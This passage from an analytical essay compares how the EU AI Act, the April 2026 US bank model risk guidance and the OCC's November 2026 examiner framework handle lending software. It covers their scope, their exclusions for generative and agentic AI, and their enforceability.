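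The European Commission's *AI Act* page defends the law by arguing that existing legislation is insufficient. The Commission argues that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly when applying for a job or benefits. This is a good argument for some extra control, but it is a stronger argument for monitoring than for paperwork before sale. A supplier's assessment does not explain individual decisions either, whereas monitoring can show whether they disadvantage a group. Raposo's objection to the burden is hard to test until suppliers have to comply.

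Even in December 2027, Article 111 will exempt most systems already in service from the duties until their design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore postpone the act's requirements by keeping an old model, even one that has become less accurate.

### American guidance for banks

American bank regulators also combine a check on a model's design with a check on its results, but without penalties. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued new guidance. The OCC's document is *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

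The guidance covers models from development and testing through monitoring. Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions suit its purpose. They also do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. For a credit score, they might ask why the bank chose certain features, and later check whether the score is still calibrated.

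Outcomes analysis of this kind tests accuracy, so it can miss discrimination. It could have missed the discrimination in the software that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. A review of conceptual soundness could have caught that fault.

The guidance applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, as well as generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision). It would cover a logistic regression, boosted trees or an ordinary deep network trained on loan records, but not a hand-written approval rule or a language model that writes loan decisions.

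The first exclusion makes sense if the only concern is statistical error, but Robodebt shows that simple arithmetic can do great damage. A bank that averaged its customers' yearly incomes in the same way could fall outside the guidance. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. Both authorities would have to use other laws to deal with such a system.

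The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the bulletin as "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules, which would soon be out of date, but a weaker one against checking outcomes, since a bank can compare approval rates or defaults without knowing how the model works. The boundary of the exclusion is also unclear. A bank that reads a language model's internal scores for "approve" and "deny" is using a generative model as an ordinary classifier, and the agencies do not explain in the bulletin how to treat this.

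The guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and according to the bulletin, examiners will not criticise a bank for not following it. In Gillis and colleagues' example, advice without a penalty would not change the lender's profits, so the lender would still choose the risky policy. The advice could help it avoid the imprecise policy, which also costs the lender money. Voluntary guidance can therefore help banks correct mistakes that hurt them, but it gives them little reason to give up profits for the sake of borrowers. Banks must still follow laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whatever kind of model they use.

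Defenders of the change argue that the old system had become a burden. In its press release, the OCC (2026) described the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said the 2011 guidance had caused uncertainty and made it harder for banks to innovate. Some validation teams had applied fixed annual reviews to models that changed continuously, and banks could not get a clear answer on whether a language model counted as a model under the guidance. The trade group CBA (2025) had asked the government to clarify how the guidance applied to AI and to take a more risk-based approach.

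The new guidance excludes language models but does not tell banks what to do instead. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this criticism, especially about agentic AI. Stanley (2026) points out in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks.

Some politicians want much stricter supervision. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies to agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to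 stay ahead of AI cyber risks.

### From excluded models to an examiners' framework

The April bulletin promised that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. Still, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, Harker argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

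On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. The framework, OCC (2026), covers many uses, including credit decisions. A footnote explains that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new document is more relevant to generative or agentic models. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

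The framework rates risk by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank gives the software, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This is a better way to decide what needs checking than the April guidance's division by type of model, because a refused applicant suffers the same loss whether a language model or a short formula made the decision.

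Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how the framework combines checks before and after deployment. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, which data it can use, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may adjust how often and how independently the system is validated based on how fast it changes, how much its answers vary, and how far it depends on an outside provider. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

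A review after every material change would keep audits from going out of date, provided that the bank learns of the change. The framework does not set a number of test runs or a permitted gap between groups, so a bank would have to choose both, and an examiner would have to judge whether the choices were sensible.

The table shows how the rules would treat three kinds of lending software.

| | April guidance | November framework | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
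|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Outside | Mentioned in the form of rules-based agents | Generally outside |
| Credit score from a trained model | Inside | Left mainly to the April guidance | Inside |
| Generative model that decides on loans | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Enforceable | No | No | Yes |

The November framework fills much of the gap in what examiners look at, but only for banks that the OCC supervises. Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no new supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. A bank that used a language model to decide on loans would therefore break no rule by ignoring the framework, although a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
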